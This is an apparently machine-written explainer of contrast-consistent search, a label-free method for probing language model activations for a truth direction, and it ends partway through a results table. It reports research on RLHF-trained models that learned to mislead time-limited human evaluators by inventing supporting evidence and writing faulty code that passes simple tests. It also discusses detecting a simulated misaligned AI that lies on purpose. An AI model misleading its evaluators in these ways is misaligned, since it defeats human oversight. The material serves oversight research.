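# Contrast-consistent search: finding a truth direction in a language model without labels

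## The problem the method was meant to solve

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for finding answers to yes-no questions from a language model's internal computations. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in December 2022 in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* and presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations the following year. The method takes two copies of each question, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and trains a small classifier on the model's internal activations to assign the two copies confident and opposite probabilities. This training uses no labels showing which answers are right. Its inventors hoped the method would recover what a model represents as true even when the model's output is false.

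### Activations, probes and prompts

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. In work on CCS, "activations" usually means only the vector that a chosen layer produces for the last token of the text. For the text "Are cats mammals? Yes", that might be a list of a thousand numbers for the token "Yes". If the text ends in "No" instead, the list is different.

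A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability:

p = σ(θ · φ + b)

Here φ stands for the activations, θ for the weights and b for a constant, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a model has only two activations, which are (2, 0.5) after "Are cats mammals? Yes" and (−1, 0.5) after "Are cats mammals? No". A probe with weights (1.5, 0) and b = 0 computes the sums 3 and −1.5, which σ converts to probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.18. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and it is a truth direction if true and false statements in general separate along it. Researchers usually find the weights by fitting them to labelled examples.

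In zero-shot prompting, the user asks the model a question without giving any worked examples and takes whichever answer has the higher probability in the model's output. For example, if the model assigns 4% to "Yes" and 3% to "No" when asked "Is 22+59=237?", the user takes its answer to be "Yes", even though the margin is small and the answer is wrong.

A model's activations can contain information about the correct answer that its output doesn't reveal. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logic problems, each with premises and a candidate conclusion. Half of the conclusions followed from the premises. In the other half, a single change of meaning, usually a flipped negation, broke the inference. The model answered YES all 1,200 times. A linear probe on its activations, trained with labels on problems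 with other logical structures, judged 89.8% of the same problems correctly.

In the same example, Villuri and colleagues found that the gap between the model's scores for YES and NO was larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones in 89% of comparisons, against 96% for the probe. The gap never fell below zero, so the model always answered YES. Moving the threshold by one fitted number raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. Most of the seemingly hidden knowledge was therefore already in the output probabilities, but a bias towards YES kept it from affecting the answers. Researchers have to correct for such a bias before they can claim that a probe reads more than the output.

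Some evidence of hidden knowledge remains after comparison with output probabilities. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) defined hidden knowledge as the existence of an internal scoring function that ranks answers more accurately than any function of the model's observable behaviour. In three models, the internal score measured more factual knowledge than any external one, with an average relative gap of 40%. In some cases, the internal score ranked the correct answer perfectly, but the model almost never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. How well such results hold up is still disputed. Villuri and colleagues found that when models write free answers, ten features of the visible answer text matched or outperformed probes on the activations.

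### Why training can produce false answers

Burns and colleagues attribute false outputs to models' training objectives. A language model first learns to imitate human text by predicting the next token. Where people commonly write something false, the false continuation is the better prediction. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called these errors imitative falsehoods in *TruthfulQA* and thought that making models larger was unlikely to fix them. That is plausible for models trained only to imitate, since a better imitator copies misconceptions more faithfully.

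The same training may still lead a model to represent the truth, because the truth helps with prediction. An accurate encyclopedia article tends to continue with true claims and a crank's pamphlet with false ones, so recognizing which of the two a text resembles helps the model predict what comes next. The model could then represent a claim as false and still continue the pamphlet with it.

Developers usually follow imitation with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge sample answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. This rewards truth only as far as the raters can recognise it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of this limit in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model of seven billion parameters to answer questions about long passages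 and another to write programs, then had people check the results under time limits of three and ten minutes. After the training, people approved the results 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often, depending on the set-up, but correctness barely improved. In one of the question-answering set-ups, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests an evaluator would think of.

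These evaluators had little time, and experts with more time would have caught more errors. The study is good evidence that ratings can reward errors, but it doesn't show whether the models represented their answers as wrong. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had detected a deliberately planted fault almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on these unplanned errors.

A probe does not rely on the model's output, but an ordinary probe needs labels, which people have to supply. This does no harm on questions that people can judge. On harder questions, the labels are either missing or record what people believe, and a probe that fits them well has learned human opinion, including its mistakes. Training only on easy questions and applying the probe to hard ones does not solve the problem. The truth and human opinion coincide on easy questions, so the labels cannot determine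 which of them the probe tracks.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center published a year before CCS, named this difficulty and gave the standard example of it. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. People use the forecast to approve plans that seem to leave the diamond safe. Some plans are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might place a screen in front of the camera or swap the diamond for a fake. The forecast would still appear to show the diamond in place. But to forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere, and the problem is to make it report that tampering.

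The obvious remedy is to add a "reporter", a component that takes the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Its training uses simple scenarios where people are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people. If the labels contain any mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

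In the report, Christiano and colleagues look for a solution that holds in the worst case. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it would fail, and one such situation is enough to reject the strategy, however unlikely. They set this standard because they fear that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability may fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. One strategy they reject this way is similar in spirit to CCS and penalises a reporter for giving inconsistent answers to different inputs. They object that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent under every check people can apply. They suspect that some such way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would determine what is true, but they call this argument far from watertight.

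Burns and colleagues kept the aim but did not require a method to work in the worst case. In their version, a researcher must answer yes-no questions with well-defined answers using only an existing language model's activations, without labels or the model's own answers. The researcher knows the correct answers but uses them only to score the method. Methods can therefore be tested by experiment, and a method can count as progress even if someone can imagine a model on which it would fail. This version also makes "knowledge" measurable. A model counts as having latent knowledge of an answer if a probe can recover that answer from its activations, whereas Christiano and colleagues had offered only informal signs of knowledge.

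The new version works only if the model can evaluate the statement and does so while processing the text. Otherwise, the activations contain nothing to find. Because people can answer the test questions, a good score does not by itself distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator.

### The claims of the paper

Burns and colleagues make five main claims for CCS, which later sections test one by one:

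1. A probe that learns without labels can answer questions more accurately, on average, than zero-shot prompting of the same model.
2. Its accuracy depends less on how the prompt words the question.
3. It stays accurate when a misleading passage at the start of the prompt makes the model's own answers worse.
4. A probe trained on one task also works on unrelated ones, even with different answer words, which suggests that a single direction serves for truth across tasks.
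5. Truth is a salient feature of the activations, so that a few examples or a much simpler method are often enough to find it.

### The larger hope

The method was meant to recover knowledge that people lack, and none of these claims concerns such knowledge. *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (Burns, 2022), a companion post, explains this purpose by imagining a future model, "GPT-n", that has learned to predict news articles from their dates so well that it can forecast next year's news. Such a model would contain information about the world that no person has, and nobody would know how to extract it. Training it on human ratings would either limit it to claims the raters can check or let false claims through.

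Burns argues for unsupervised methods on the grounds that their success on questions people can answer tells us something about how they will do on questions people cannot answer. Because these methods use no labels, there is no basic difference for them between the two kinds of question. A method that relies on human labels has none to use once the questions become too hard for people, so its success on easy questions is a poor guide to the hard ones. Reading the model's output needs no labels either, but its success on easy questions does not provide the same evidence, because the output is a prediction of what people would write.

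Burns argues that such a search could succeed because neural networks tend to learn features that are useful for their task and often represent them simply, as directions in activation space. Truth also has a logical structure that few other features share: when a statement is true, its negation is false. Researchers can search for a feature with that structure without knowing whether any statement is true.

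GPT-n would also have to represent the truth of sentences that no person can judge, and it might not. MuZero, a game-playing program, has superhuman concepts with no connection to language, and a language model's best information could be similarly disconnected from sentences. Burns responds with the example of a prompt that contains a series of very hard questions, each with its correct answer, followed by one more question. A good enough predictor should continue the pattern with a correct answer if it has the information, but to do this it has to represent that the earlier answers were true. If a model does not represent truth by default, researchers could adjust the prompt or the training until it assigns some probability to its text coming from a truthful author who knows more than people do. Burns expects it to be much easier to make a model represent whether a statement is true than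 to make it output that judgment.

The human simulator problem remains in another form. GPT-n still predicts human text, so it will also represent what a person would say. That feature respects negation too, because someone who accepts a statement rejects its opposite. Burns concedes that CCS might well find this feature instead, and proposes finding every truth-like feature. After the first, one would search for another that satisfies the same logical conditions but is uncorrelated with the first, and so on until no more turn up. Burns expects the list to be short, because it is useful for a model to represent whether a claim is true and whether people would think so, but of little use to represent what Bill Gates in particular would think. If the model's own belief is on the list, one to three bits of information should be enough to pick it out, and even ten bits would mean only 1,024 candidates.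 Critics later disputed that the list would be short.

If only two candidate features remain, one for what the model believes and one for what a person would say, Burns uses an idea from Beth Barnes to tell them apart. GPT-n can answer some questions that people can't, such as whether a conjecture that mathematicians haven't settled is true. On these questions, the feature for what a person would say should be near 50/50, while the feature for the model's belief should give a confident yes or no. Comparing the two on a batch of hard questions identifies the model's belief without anyone knowing the answers. The test requires people to be unsure when they don't know the answer, because if they were confidently wrong, both features would look equally certain.

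The problem is harder if GPT-n also represents what a misaligned AI system would say, meaning one whose aims conflict with its makers' aims. Such a system may know as much as GPT-n, so confidence no longer distinguishes its answers from GPT-n's own beliefs. Burns suggests looking at where the two candidates disagree. If one is the model's beliefs and the other is the simulated system's answers, they disagree exactly where that system lies. A system that lies on purpose has to keep track of when it is lying, so the disagreements should be easier to predict from the representations behind the liar's answers than from those behind the honest ones. This assumes that the simulated system does not know about the test. Burns also assumes throughout the post that GPT-n does not actively try to obscure its activations.

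## How the method works, step by step

CCS leaves the language model's own weights unchanged and adjusts only those of the probe. The finished probe can then answer further questions.

### Building contrast pairs

The two copies of a question q form a contrast pair. The text x⁺ ends in the first possible answer and x⁻ in the second. Burns and colleagues give the example of a film review, for which x⁺ is:

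> Q: Is the sentiment of "I loved this movie." positive or negative? A: positive

The text x⁻ is identical to x⁺ except that its last word is "negative". Exactly one of the two texts is true, so identifying it answers the question. A researcher can write both texts without knowing the answer.

The two answers can be "Yes" and "No" or any other pair that exclude each other. AG News, for instance, is a collection of news articles on four topics. For each article, Burns and colleagues listed the correct topic and a random wrong one in random order as choice 1 and choice 2, then ended one text with "choice 1" and the other with "choice 2". They needed labels to make sure the correct topic was among the choices. They also balanced the labels in each dataset, so that each answer was right equally often. The probe never sees these labels in training, but researchers couldn't prepare the data this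 way for questions nobody can answer.

Because results can depend on the wording of a prompt, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* used about nine prompts per dataset and normally trained each probe on all of them together.

### Reading the activations

The researcher records the last token's activations for each text, by default in the model's last layer. This gives two vectors for each question, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, reran the method on two of the original models. The vectors have 1,024 numbers in UnifiedQA, which was trained to answer questions, and 4,096 in GPT-J, which was trained only to predict text.

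The method uses activations from the last token because those at tokens before the answer are the same for both texts in a pair. The texts are identical up to the answer, and in a model such as GPT-J, which processes text from left to right, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it.

UnifiedQA and some other models have two parts, an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the output. To read the decoder's activations, Burns and colleagues gave the question to the encoder and the candidate answer to the decoder. To read the encoder's activations, they gave it both the question and the answer and left the decoder's input empty. With only the question, the encoder's activations would have been identical for both candidate answers, leaving no difference for a probe to detect. They tried both parts and used the one that generally led to a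 lower training loss, which can be measured without labels.

### Normalizing each half

The vectors φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻) differ in two main ways: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true and the other false. CCS is meant to find the difference between true and false, but the difference between "Yes" and "No" is present in every pair and easy to find. Normalization removes or at least reduces the "Yes"/"No" difference.

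The researcher puts all the texts ending in "Yes" in one half and all the texts ending in "No" in the other. For each half, they compute the mean of the activations, μ⁺ or μ⁻, and the standard deviation, s⁺ or s⁻, separately for every number in the vector. The normalized activations are:

φ̃(x⁺) = (φ(x⁺) − μ⁺) / s⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = (φ(x⁻) − μ⁻) / s⁻

Both halves now have a mean of zero and no longer form two separate clusters. According to Burns and colleagues, CCS doesn't work without subtracting the means, while the division matters less. In their experiments, they used a simpler rescaling based on the average length of the vectors in each half, instead of dividing by standard deviations.

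The means come from the data, so a trained probe can't be applied directly to a single question of a new kind. When Burns and colleagues applied a probe to a dataset it wasn't trained on, they normalized that dataset with its own means. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, also computed separate means for each prompt template. A user therefore needs a batch of similar questions, but not their answers.

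### The probe and its two losses

The probe has the form given earlier, but it takes the normalized activations of a text x as its input:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b)

In place of labels, training uses two conditions that the correct probabilities would satisfy, and it penalizes the probe for violating them.

One condition is that the probabilities of the two texts add up to one. The consistency loss measures how far a pair is from this:

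L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

If a probe gives the two texts 0.9 and 0.1, the consistency loss is zero. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.6, the loss is (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.25. The condition comes from logic but is weak. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) points out that one would expect it to hold for any property with two opposite values, not only truth.

On its own, the consistency loss has a useless solution. A probe whose weights and constant are all zero gives every text a probability of 0.5, and since 0.5 and 0.5 add up to one, its loss is zero. The confidence loss makes this solution costly:

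L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The confidence loss is the square of the smaller of the two probabilities, so it is near zero only if at least one text has a probability near zero. For 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.25. Burns and colleagues compare this term to the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. Minimizing this term alone also allows a useless solution. With a large negative b, the probe gives every text a probability near zero, so neither the statement nor its negation counts as true. The confidence loss is then near zero, but the consistency loss is close to 1.

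The full loss adds the two terms and averages them over all n contrast pairs:

L_CCS = (1/n) Σ [L_consistency + L_confidence]

The table shows the loss for a single pair at several combinations of probabilities. Its last column uses a later version of the confidence loss.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Sum | Sum, symmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
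| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The sum is zero only when the two probabilities are confident and opposite. A probe that ignores the text and always gives the same probability k has a loss of (2k − 1)² + k², or 5k² − 4k + 1. This is lowest at k = 0.4, where it equals 0.2. Roger uses 0.2 as a reference level because a probe with a higher loss meets the two conditions less well than a fixed guess of 0.4.

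One would expect the best fixed guess to lie at 0.5 or to have a mirror image above it. It doesn't, because the confidence loss rewards probabilities near 0 and ignores probabilities near 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason to want this downward bias and corrected it with a symmetric version:

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²

The symmetric version treats fixed guesses of 0.4 and 0.6 as equally good. It gives the same value as the original when the two probabilities of a pair add up to one, so the correction affects only inconsistent pairs. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* adopted the symmetric version. The original is still in use, for example in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect fabricated claims in language model output.

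### Training and prediction

Burns and colleagues start from random weights, scaled so that the weight vector has length one. They then adjust the weights and the constant to lower the loss, using AdamW, a standard optimization algorithm, with a learning rate of 0.01 for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Different starting points can lead to different probes, so they repeat the training 10 times and keep the probe with the lowest loss, which also requires no labels. Training is fast because even for GPT-J there are only 4,097 numbers to fit.

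The loss doesn't limit the size of the weights. Once a probe separates the two texts of every pair, doubling its weights pushes the probabilities closer to 0 and 1 and lowers the loss further. AdamW counteracts this with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Roger notes that the original training used AdamW's default decay of 0.01. When he removed it, the loss on new questions became much worse and accuracy fell somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues trained without weight decay. They also reported the results of all 50 random starts, instead of only the best run, because they wanted to know how reliable the method is.

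To answer a question, the probe computes a probability for each of the two texts. Both p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) estimate the probability that the first answer is right. They may differ, since training only encourages consistency, so the method averages them:

p̃(q) = ½ [p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

The prediction is "Yes" if p̃(q) is greater than 0.5. For example, if the probabilities of the "Yes" and "No" texts are 0.9 and 0.6, then p̃(q) = ½ (0.9 + (1 − 0.6)) = 0.65, so the prediction is "Yes".

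A little algebra simplifies this rule. The average is above 0.5 whenever p(x⁺) is larger than p(x⁻). Since σ rises steadily, this is the case whenever θ · φ̃(x⁺) is larger than θ · φ̃(x⁻). The constant b is the same on both sides and drops out. The answer therefore depends only on the sign of

θ · [φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)]

A probe can give the right answer even when its probabilities are inconsistent. In the example of 0.9 and 0.6, the probe rates both texts as probably true, although they can't both be, but the text with the higher probability may still be the true one. Burns and colleagues list better calibration of the probabilities among the improvements still to make.

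The code as first released is not reliable for running the method. Roger, who worked with a corrected copy, reports major bugs in both the public repository and a separate zip file. An unsigned list, *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, also includes bugs in both. For instance, the probe in the repository lacked the function σ, so its outputs were not probabilities. That error need not affect the published results, because the experiments used the code in the zip file. According to the list, the zip file's code added a space and an end-of-text marker after the answer in GPT-J's inputs. This would have moved the last token away from the answer, but the list gives no estimate of how much it changed the results.

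### An example in two dimensions

A hypothetical model with two activations can show what normalization does. The first activation is +5 when the answer token is "Yes" and −5 when it is "No". The second is +1 when the text is true and −1 when it is false. There are four questions, and the right answer is "Yes" for two and "No" for the other two.

| Right answer | φ(x⁺) | φ(x⁻) | φ̃(x⁺) | φ̃(x⁻) |
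|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (two questions) | (5, 1) | (−5, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| No (two questions) | (5, −1) | (−5, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |

A probe with weights (3, 0) and b = 0, applied to the activations before normalization, uses only the answer token. For all four questions, the weighted sums are 15 and −15, which give probabilities of about 0.9999997 and 0.0000003. These add up to one and the smaller one is nearly zero, so the loss is only about 10⁻¹³. But the probe predicts "Yes" for every question, which is wrong for half of them.

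A probe with weights (0, 3) uses only truth. Its weighted sums are 3 and −3, which σ turns into about 0.953 and 0.047. The true text always receives the higher value, so all four answers are right. But the loss is 0.047², or about 0.002, which is far larger than the useless probe's loss. Training to minimize the loss would therefore lead to a probe that uses the answer token instead of truth.

The last two columns of the table show the normalized activations. The mean of the "Yes" half is (5, 0) and the mean of the "No" half is (−5, 0), so subtracting them sets the first activation to zero everywhere. The second keeps its values, because each half contains as many true texts as false ones. (The example leaves out the division by standard deviations, because the first activation doesn't vary within a half and so has a standard deviation of zero.) The probe with weights (3, 0) now gives every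 text a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.25. The probe with weights (0, 3) still gives the right answers with a loss of about 0.002, so minimizing the loss now favours this probe.

This works because the right answers are balanced between "Yes" and "No". If the right answer were "Yes" to all four questions, every text in the "Yes" half would have activations (5, 1) and every text in the "No" half would have (−5, −1). These are also the means of the two halves, so normalization would turn every vector into (0, 0), removing the information about truth along with the information about the answer token. A probe would then give every text the same probability, whatever its weights. Its loss would be at least 0.2, and p̃ would always be 0.5, so it would make no prediction. No other treatment of these activations could help, because the texts that end in "Yes" would be exactly the true ones.

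Between these extremes, normalization weakens the truth signal for the more common answer. With three "Yes" questions and one "No" question, the second activation has a mean of 0.5 in one half and −0.5 in the other, so the normalized values are ±0.5 for the "Yes" questions and ±1.5 for the "No" question. The weights (0, 3) still give the right answer for all four questions, but the probability given to a true text in the "Yes" half drops from 0.95 to 0.82. If nine in ten answers are "Yes", the values for those questions shrink to ±0.2, and in a real model other variation could easily hide such a small difference.

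The simplified prediction rule gives the reason. If both halves have the same scale, the prediction is "Yes" when

θ · [φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻)] > θ · [μ⁺ − μ⁻]

The left side is the difference between the two texts of one question, and the right side is the average of this difference over the dataset. Normalization thus makes the average a threshold, and the prediction is "Yes" only for questions whose difference is above it. Calibrated zero-shot prompting similarly corrects a model's preference for one answer by moving the threshold until half of the predictions are "Yes". Both corrections suit data in which the two answers are about equally common.

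### What subtracting the mean leaves behind

In the example, the answer token changes the activations by the same amount in every text, so subtracting the mean removes its effect completely. In a real model, the effect may vary from question to question, and subtracting the mean leaves that variation in place. This is why Farquhar and colleagues say that normalization only partly removes the difference between the two halves. Critics of CCS can object that a probe might still detect the answer token from the remaining variation.

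For example, suppose the first activation is +5 for "Yes" and −5 for "No" on nine questions out of ten, and the reverse on the tenth. The means of the two halves are then 4 and −4. After subtraction, the nine ordinary questions have values of 1 and −1, and the reversed one has −9 and 9. A probe with weights (3, 0) has a loss of about 0.002, as low as that of the truth probe, and predicts "Yes" nine times out of ten. Both halves now have a mean of zero, but the reversed questions shifted the original means enough that subtracting them leaves the other questions' "Yes" and "No" values on opposite sides of zero. A comment under Roger's post points out that a linear classifier can sometimes beat chance even when the means are equal, because outliers strongly affect a mean.

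Even a better form of normalization could not remove this leftover without also removing activations that encode truth, because normalization uses only the activations' values. An activation that follows the answer token on nine questions out of ten has the same pattern of values as one that encodes truth in a dataset where nine answers out of ten are "Yes".

The effect of the token can also vary in strength. Suppose the first activation is 6 and −6 for half of the questions and 4 and −4 for the rest. The means are 5 and −5, and subtracting them leaves 1 and −1 for the first group and −1 and 1 for the second. A probe with weights (3, 0) again has a loss of about 0.002. Its predictions divide the questions by how strongly the answer token affects the activation, which may be unrelated to the right answer.

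The reversed case seems unlikely for a plain "Yes" or "No", since the model would have to represent the word it has just read as its opposite, and do so for both texts of a pair. If reversals occurred independently in each text, at the same rate of one in ten, many pairs would become inconsistent and the loss would rise to about 0.25, worse than a fixed guess. Variation in strength is more plausible, because the activations for a word depend on the words before it. On balanced data, however, a probe that followed either kind of leftover would answer about half of the questions correctly, but the probes Burns and colleagues trained averaged 71%. So the answer token cannot be what CCS usually finds, though it may be one reason some probes score close to chance.

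A researcher can partly check for the problem without labels by counting the probe's predictions. If nearly all of them are "Yes" and the questions give no reason to expect this, the probe has probably found the answer token. Counting would not reveal a probe that follows the strength of the token, since its predictions could be evenly split. The danger is greater with a nonlinear probe, which Burns and colleagues say can also work, because it could combine several activations that each reflect the token with occasional errors and recover the token more reliably than any one of them does.

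### Which side is true

After training, the probe sorts the questions into two groups, those with p̃ above 0.5 and those below. The rule in the previous steps labels the first group "Yes", but the loss doesn't guarantee that this is correct. In the two-dimensional example, the weights (0, −3) give true texts a probability of 0.047 and false texts 0.953. The loss is about 0.002, the same as for (0, 3), but all four answers are wrong. More generally, reversing the signs of θ and b turns every probability p into 1 − p. This never changes the symmetric loss, and it leaves the original loss unchanged for any pair whose two probabilities add up to one. The random start determines which of the two opposite probes training produces.

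Burns and colleagues used labels to choose between each probe's predictions and their reverse when they evaluated the probes. They computed the accuracy of both on each test set and reported the higher figure. As Roger notes, this takes one bit of information from the test labels. It also means that no reported accuracy can fall below 50%. If a probe guessed at random on a test set of 400 questions, the higher figure would average about 52%, so 50% is slightly too low as a measure of chance.

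Later researchers have mostly handled the sign in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues call the step truth-disambiguation and also base it on accuracy. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which compares CCS with a newer method that also trains without labels, reports CCS results for the better of the two directions and the best layer. Choosing the layer this way also uses labels, and CCS was sensitive to the layer. *OpenHalDet* fixes the direction with labels from the training set and uses the test labels only for scoring.

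If nobody knows the answers, researchers can't use accuracy to determine which of the probe's two groups is the true one. Burns and colleagues propose using logic instead. They start with two statements that the probe puts in different groups, such as "Cats are mammals" and "22+59=237". If the probe is right to separate them, one is true and the other false, even if nobody knows which. Joining them with "and" then gives a false statement, so whichever group the probe puts it in is the false group. Joining them with "or" gives a true statement, which the probe should put in the other group. If the probe puts both combinations in the same group, it has misclassified at least one of the four statements, and researchers can detect this without labels.

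Every "and" statement built in this way is false, so if a batch contained only these statements, normalization would erase their truth value when it subtracted the means, just as it would in the dataset where every answer was "Yes". Adding an equal number of "or" statements, which are all true, would restore the balance. But every "and" statement in the batch would then be false and every "or" statement true, so a researcher would want to include other compound statements as well.

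The proposal also requires the model to work out whether a compound statement is true and to represent the result along the same direction as for simple statements. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) report using conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*. A blog post, *CCS on compound sentences*, gives reason for caution. It describes about 500 evaluations on two of Meta's language models. In Llama 2 70B, probes trained on simple sentences usually did not perform as well on compound ones, and vice versa. There was some transfer in the newer Llama 3 70B. If a probe cannot judge compound statements, the way it groups them does not help determine the sign.

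Researchers who are willing to use a few labels can choose the direction more easily by including some questions whose answers they know and picking the direction that gets most of them right. For a probe that is correct 71% of the time, 21 such questions would identify the right direction in about 98% of cases, if its errors are independent. The questions can be easy, so this is possible even when nobody can judge the answers to the rest. However, a human simulator, which tracks what people would believe rather than what is true, would pass the same test.

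## Accuracy compared with zero-shot prompting

Burns and colleagues' first claim is that CCS is more accurate on average than zero-shot prompting. They tested it on six language models and ten datasets. Averaged over five of the six models, CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot prompting. CCS's lead varies greatly between models.

### The benchmark

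The newest of the six models date from 2021. Besides GPT-J and UnifiedQA, the models are T5 and T0, which have an encoder and a decoder like UnifiedQA, and RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which have only an encoder. RoBERTa and DeBERTa were trained to fill in hidden words, so they don't write continuations.

| Type of task | Datasets | What the model has to decide | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | IMDB, Amazon | Whether a film or product review is positive or negative | 13, 11 |
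| Topic | AG News, DBpedia-14 | Which of two topics fits a text | 8, 8 |
| Inference | RTE, QNLI | Whether a text implies a statement; whether a paragraph answers a question | 11, 5 |
| Story completion | COPA, Story Cloze | Which sentence is the likelier cause or effect; which ending fits a story | 10, 9 |
| Question answering | BoolQ | Whether the answer to a question is yes or no | 10 |
| Common sense | PIQA | Which of two solutions to a practical problem works | 11 |

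Burns and colleagues turned every dataset into questions with two possible answers. For AG News and DBpedia-14, which sorts texts into 14 categories, they offered the correct category and a random wrong one. They drew 1,000 questions from each dataset, or 500 from the smaller COPA, with each answer right equally often. They trained on 60% of the questions and tested on the remaining 40%, or 3,800 questions.

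Burns et al. took or adapted most of their prompts from those written for T0. They trained a separate CCS probe for each model and dataset and averaged the accuracy over prompts and datasets. For the supervised ceiling, they trained a logistic regression on the same training questions with the correct labels. Its input combined the normalized activations of both texts in a pair.

### How the models gave zero-shot answers

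Models that can generate text give zero-shot answers directly. The two possible answers to a question may differ in length, however, and in PIQA each is a full sentence. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to have lower probabilities even when they are right. Burns and colleagues therefore averaged the logarithms of the token probabilities. Suppose one answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and the other has one token with probability 0.3. The products are 0.2 and 0.3, so the short answer scores higher. Averaging the logarithms is equivalent to comparing √0.2, or about 0.45, with 0.3, so the long answer scores higher.

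RoBERTa and DeBERTa needed another approach, natural language inference, in which a model reads two passages and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (2019) proposed using this skill to classify texts without labelled examples. For instance, a model can classify a review as positive by deciding whether it implies the sentence "This review is positive". *Universal Natural Language Processing with Limited Annotations* (Yin, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to question answering and other tasks with few labelled examples.

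Burns and colleagues trained RoBERTa and DeBERTa on MNLI, a large inference dataset outside the benchmark. For zero-shot prompting, they scored each answer by the probability of implication minus the probability of contradiction. They used the same retrained models for CCS. The CCS probe used no labels, but these two models had already learned from MNLI's many human labels, and RTE, one of the benchmark's datasets, is also an inference task.

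### Calibration

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) studied the bias of OpenAI's GPT-3 towards particular answers. When the prompt contains worked examples, GPT-3 tends to repeat answers that appear often in them or near the end. Even without examples, it is more likely to output words that are common in its training data. On DBpedia, where all categories were equally frequent, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

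Zhao and colleagues measured the bias with an empty question and corrected for it. When they replaced the review in one prompt with "N/A", GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. They divided each answer's probability by its probability for the empty question. If a real review gets 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative", the results are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the prediction changes to "Negative". In another sentiment prompt, moving the threshold from 50% to 68% would have given an accuracy of 94%.

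Burns and colleagues used a variant that needs a batch of questions instead of an empty one. If l₊ and l₋ are the model's scores for the two answers, they predicted the first answer when

l₊ > l₋ + γ

and chose the threshold γ so that half of the predictions were the first answer. Suppose l₊ − l₋ is 3.0, 2.6, 1.1 and 0.7 for four questions. Without calibration, the model gives the first answer every time and gets half of a balanced set right. With γ = 2, it gives the first answer only to the first two questions, and if those are the two where it is correct, the accuracy rises to 100%.

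This calibration uses no individual labels. It relies on the answers being balanced, but so does the normalization in CCS, so the comparison is fair in this respect.

Calibration improved zero-shot accuracy for every model, by between 2.6 points (T0) and 7.7 points (DeBERTa). CCS led calibrated zero-shot prompting by 4.0 points and uncalibrated prompting by 8.4. About half of its lead over a model's raw answers was therefore due to a bias that can be corrected with one number per set of predictions.

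### Results by model

The table gives accuracy in percent. The "Lead" column is the accuracy of CCS minus that of calibrated zero-shot prompting, in percentage points.

| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Lead | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | −2.2 | 79.8 |
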